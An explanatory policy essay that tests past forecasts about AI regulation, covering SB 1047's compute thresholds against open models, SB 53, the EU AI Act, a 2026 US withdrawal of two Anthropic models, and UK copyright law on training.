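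The result of this backtest also depends on the draft of the bill. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 had no $100 million condition. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause would have covered more models each year as developers learned to get more from less computing. Wiener removed the clause after criticism. The claim that the bill would soon cover most good models was reasonable in May but much weaker by August.

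### Did later open models cross the line?

Opponents had a good answer to the Llama example. AI developers were using several times more computing power each year, so Meta's next generation of models might well exceed 10^26 operations. Meta would then be responsible for a model that other people could alter.

More than two years of model releases make it possible to check claims about AI laws, although developers often don't say how much computing they used. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same as Meta's own figure.

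Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed to train them. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold.

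| Model | Weights published | Active parameters | Training compared with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 38% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | About 3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | 55 billion | Would need about 300 trillion tokens to reach it |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 104 billion | Would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach it |

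Nvidia, a Californian company, released Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion total parameters (Nvidia 2026). *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* ranks it among the best models from an American developer, though not in the top tier for performance. The model is very unlikely to have reached the threshold, which would have required roughly twenty times as much training text as Kimi K2 used.

Kimi K3 is the hardest release to judge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company published the weights on 27 July. To reach 10^26 operations in its main training run, Moonshot would have needed about ten times the text it used for K2, and it probably used less. But the rule of thumb behind this estimate leaves out the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks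 by trial and error. Developers now use a lot of computing power on those stages, so K3 may have passed 10^26 operations when they are included.

Grok 3 was clearly above SB 1047's threshold. Musk promised in August 2025 to release it as an open model in about six months (The Decoder, *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*) and repeated the promise the following February (TechBriefly, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, 2026). Under the bill, xAI would have had to test the model and judge its risk reasonable before releasing it, which would probably not have been difficult for a year-old model. Epoch AI found in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best open models had been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January, so people could already download something at least as capable. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person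 could reasonably get elsewhere.

So far, the opponents' reply has not held up well for open models, mainly because developers found ways to build them with less computing. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024) predicted that an earlier draft would either cover almost no large models or block all large open-source development. He was right about the known open models, though he based this on the bill's definition of AI, not on how much computing they used. But he was wrong about closed models, since the text would have covered Grok 3 and the others that passed the threshold.

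The same evidence counts against the claim that SB 1047 would have prevented a harm. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he thought that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat two leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). If K3 fell below the bill's threshold, SB 1047 would not have covered it. Even if K3 was covered, California would have had trouble enforcing the law against a company in Beijing.

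### What a backtest misses

Checking a claim against released models misses any model that was never funded. Suppose an investor in 2025 had to choose between a company planning a large open model and one planning a closed product. The prospect of SB 1047 might have changed the choice, even though neither company had yet trained a model the bill covered. Detecting this effect would take a study of investment, like those economists have done on the GDPR.

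In April 2025 Meta previewed a much larger open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and then postponed it. SB 1047 did not cause the delay, because Newsom had vetoed the bill. If he had signed it, many people would have blamed the law for a delay that happened without it.

A vague rule can discourage people from doing things it doesn't clearly forbid. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who opposed SB 1047, said he would struggle to know how to comply. The final text required "reasonable care" against "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which included other grave harms of comparable severity to those it named. The maximum civil penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing for a first violation and 30 per cent after that, or $10 million and then $30 million if the computing cost $100 million. The state could also seek punitive damages, for which the bill set no maximum. Understanding AI predicted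 that a cautious lawyer would advise Meta not to release a covered model.

Critics feared that Meta would have to answer for whatever strangers did with modified copies of Llama, since, as Howard pointed out, a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can entirely change a model's behaviour. The final definition of a covered "derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it leaves out the cheap modifications that worried critics most. But the developer still had to consider whether its original model might "materially enable" a critical harm, and a court might have decided that removing the model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars was a foreseeable use. A backtest can establish that a rule covers a model, but not how a judge would have read a phrase like "materially enable".

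Supporters of SB 1047 expected its burden to be light. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, says that leading developers already did similar testing and that a company could still publish a covered model's weights after reasonable tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get. He also told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a company from releasing a model, that was a sign somebody should have stopped the release. Ian Betteridge replied to Sinofsky with much the same argument.

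Finally, a backtest assumes that developers would have trained the same models under the rule. A company planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could have stopped at 0.9 × 10^26 with little loss, much as French firms stay at 49 employees. Andreessen Horowitz feared that the threshold would cover more and more start-ups as computing grew cheaper, and compared it with 1990s export controls on supercomputers that would now apply to a smartphone. But because the bill also had a $100 million condition, cheaper computing would have let developers use more operations before it applied. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price halved, a developer could use twice as many. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar amount could have changed only with inflation.

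Andreessen Horowitz also said that early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised that much money, which is different from spending it on one model. Still, the bill would have covered at least one start-up. xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok 3, which it had trained on about 200,000 specialised chips.

### How forecasts of regulatory costs have fared

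SB 1047 never took effect, so predictions about its effects can't be checked against what happened. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, a 2000 paper by the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, makes that comparison for 28 rules that did take effect, most of them American environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts of total cost made beforehand were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. For the other 11, they were about right or the evidence was unclear.

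The forecasts for the environmental and workplace rules did better on unit cost, the cost of each piece of equipment or each ton of pollution removed. These estimates were often accurate, and they were too high about as often as too low. The totals were too high mainly because the rules had less effect than officials expected. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter, but only 600 do. The forecast is $1 billion and the real cost is $600 million, even though the agency had the price of a filter right. The rule also removes less pollution than the agency promised, so the agency overestimated the benefits too.

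Unlike the other rules, those that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, consistently had lower unit costs than forecast, partly because companies found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

These results give some reason to discount a forecast that an AI law will be ruinously expensive to obey, but they are much weaker evidence about claims that a law would have prevented a breakthrough. Harrington and his colleagues could include only rules that somebody had studied afterwards, and they compared direct costs, which leave out any product that a rule stopped a company from inventing. The forecasts also came mostly from government agencies, whereas many predictions about AI laws come from companies that want to defeat them. Rogers found large effects on invention when the FDA relaxed its rules on medical devices, so a low compliance cost does not prove that a rule did little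 harm.

For AI laws, the record is very short.

| Rule | When it applied | Time elapsed by early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | From August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | 16 months; 4 months with fines | Any company offering such a model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | 11 months | Mainly the largest developers |
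| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Lasted 19 days | One company |

None of these rules has a proper comparison group. The EU's duties and SB 53 bind nearly every large developer, wherever it is based, so the companies they do not cover are mostly too small to compare. Anthropic's closest rival is not a proper comparison either, because the same government put pressure on it within weeks.

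### SB 53

A year after the veto, California adopted a milder law by the same senator. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above the compute threshold. Unlike the rule of thumb used above, the law's count explicitly includes later fine-tuning and trial-and-error training, so a model could qualify even if its main training run stayed below the threshold.

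According to a California Assembly committee, SB 53 would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. The law sets no standard that the plan must meet and, unlike SB 1047, does not ban releasing an unreasonably risky model. The text, in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

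Opponents mostly warned about a patchwork of different state laws. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked him to imagine the Space Race if regulation had tied up California's aerospace industry. OpenAI named no specific rule in this prevention claim, and the aerospace industry worked largely under federal contracts with many requirements. Anthropic endorsed the bill. When Newsom signed it, he said it would protect the public while the industry continued to thrive.

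Anthropic and OpenAI have both released new leading models since the law took effect, and there is no prominent case of a company withholding one and blaming SB 53. This is unsurprising, since the law largely requires companies to publish documents that many of them already wrote. These releases are weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have imposed audits, a release ban and much larger penalties. The supporters' forecast is just as hard to judge, because the past eleven months would probably have passed without an AI catastrophe even if there had been no law.

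### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. Epoch AI has identified more than 30 models above that threshold, including Llama 3.1, which used almost four times the threshold amount. California's vetoed bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 but the EU law does, so a claim that "AI regulation" would have prevented a model is far too broad.

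In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code would throttle the development and release of frontier models in Europe. The European Commission and other supporters said clear rules would give companies legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code.

Some products had already reached Europe late or not at all. Andreessen Horowitz said in its 2024 letter that Apple and Meta were keeping AI models out of the EU because of its regulations, and noted that SB 1047 resembled the AI Act. But neither company was reacting mainly to the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones. Meta was concerned about data protection rules because it wanted to train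 on Europeans' posts. It then barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, and of Llama 4, released the following April.

The Meta case is evidence that European law can keep a model from European users. But it began before the AI Act's duties applied, so it supports a claim about data protection law rather than the AI Act. Europeans also had alternatives. In September 2024, the French company Mistral published the weights of Pixtral, which could also read images.

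Comparing the European and American launch dates of every major model before and after August 2025 would help test Kaplan's forecast. It would support him if the gaps between those dates had grown most for models above 10^25 operations. The Commission has been able to fine companies for only four months, so even a careful comparison would provide little evidence yet of how developers behave under enforcement.

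### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government went further than any of these laws and took models off the market. *The problem with U.S. AI policy* (Nusca, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed the hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Officials then pressed OpenAI to restrict early access to its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners.

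Coverage and compliance are not in doubt here, since Anthropic obeyed and customers lost the models for 19 days. OpenAI's release was also late, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" to its models after talking to the government. Outsiders can't tell whether those changes made the models safer or less useful, but a backtest would miss this kind of change in behaviour.

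Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune that the government was right to act on an urgent risk, but that companies could not plan without clear rules. Legal experts doubted that export controls, which were not designed for models that people use over the internet, would have survived a court challenge. A court might therefore have ended a longer ban.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 34 days after the withdrawal, and published its weights 11 days later. This gives some idea of how soon a replacement would have arrived if the ban had been permanent. Fortune reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. The comparison is imperfect because K3 beat Fable in a test of only one kind of programming and may be worse at other things.

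David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, cited K3 to argue against regulation. Like Representative Arrington's worry about China, his argument is about where breakthroughs happen, not whether they happen. Chris Hyams's point that many Chinese innovations build on American models may apply here. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of training on large numbers of Claude's answers. If that training helped much, the 34-day estimate would be misleadingly short.

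The same difficulty applies to claims that the order prevented cyberattacks. Withdrawing Mythos could have denied attackers access to it for 19 days. But if K3 has comparable hacking abilities, attackers could get them by downloading its weights from 27 July, and no government can recall published weights.

### Is it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain?

In September 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in the country. He was explaining why he saw no need for a bill to ban superintelligence. If he is right, copyright law has already kept frontier model development out of Britain, though nobody wrote it for that purpose.

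Breese (2026) asked lawyers about the statement for *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, and John Buyers of the firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on its own material or on material it has licensed. Copying other people's work without permission can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil lawsuit by the owner, not a prosecution. British law allows copying for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, which doesn't help a company that wants to sell its model.

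A more accurate version of the claim is that copyright makes training a frontier model in Britain expensive and legally risky, so companies do it elsewhere. This is consistent with the best-known court case, in which Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training an image generator on its pictures. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain, and dropped that part of its case. The High Court also held that the model itself was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. A company could therefore train abroad and offer the finished model in Britain.

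But companies may train models abroad for reasons other than copyright. Narayan himself also blamed Britain's lack of electricity and data centres. He put the country's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, while his department had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024 and expects between 3.3 and 6.3 by 2030. The 200,000 chips behind Grok 3 would need about 0.3 gigawatts, which Britain could supply only by taking a large share of its capacity from other users. Changing copyright law alone might have brought few training runs to Britain.

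France is a rough comparison. EU law lets companies copy published material for data mining unless the owner has opted out, and Mistral is based in Paris. But Mistral is only one company, and it also had founders from leading laboratories and strong support from the French government. Britain has Google DeepMind, whose London researchers work on models that Google can train in any of its data centres, so British law may have moved the computing elsewhere but not much of the research.

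This kind of relocation does little for safety, because Britons can still use models trained in America or China, with whatever dangers they have. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Meta's treatment of the EU makes this a reasonable worry about some products from some companies. The risk may be greater for Britain, because companies have more reason to put up with the EU's rules to reach its much larger market.

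The courts may also change how far British copyright law reaches. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If the judges decide that a model trained on copied pictures is an infringing copy, a company could face claims for bringing such a model into Britain, wherever it trained the model.
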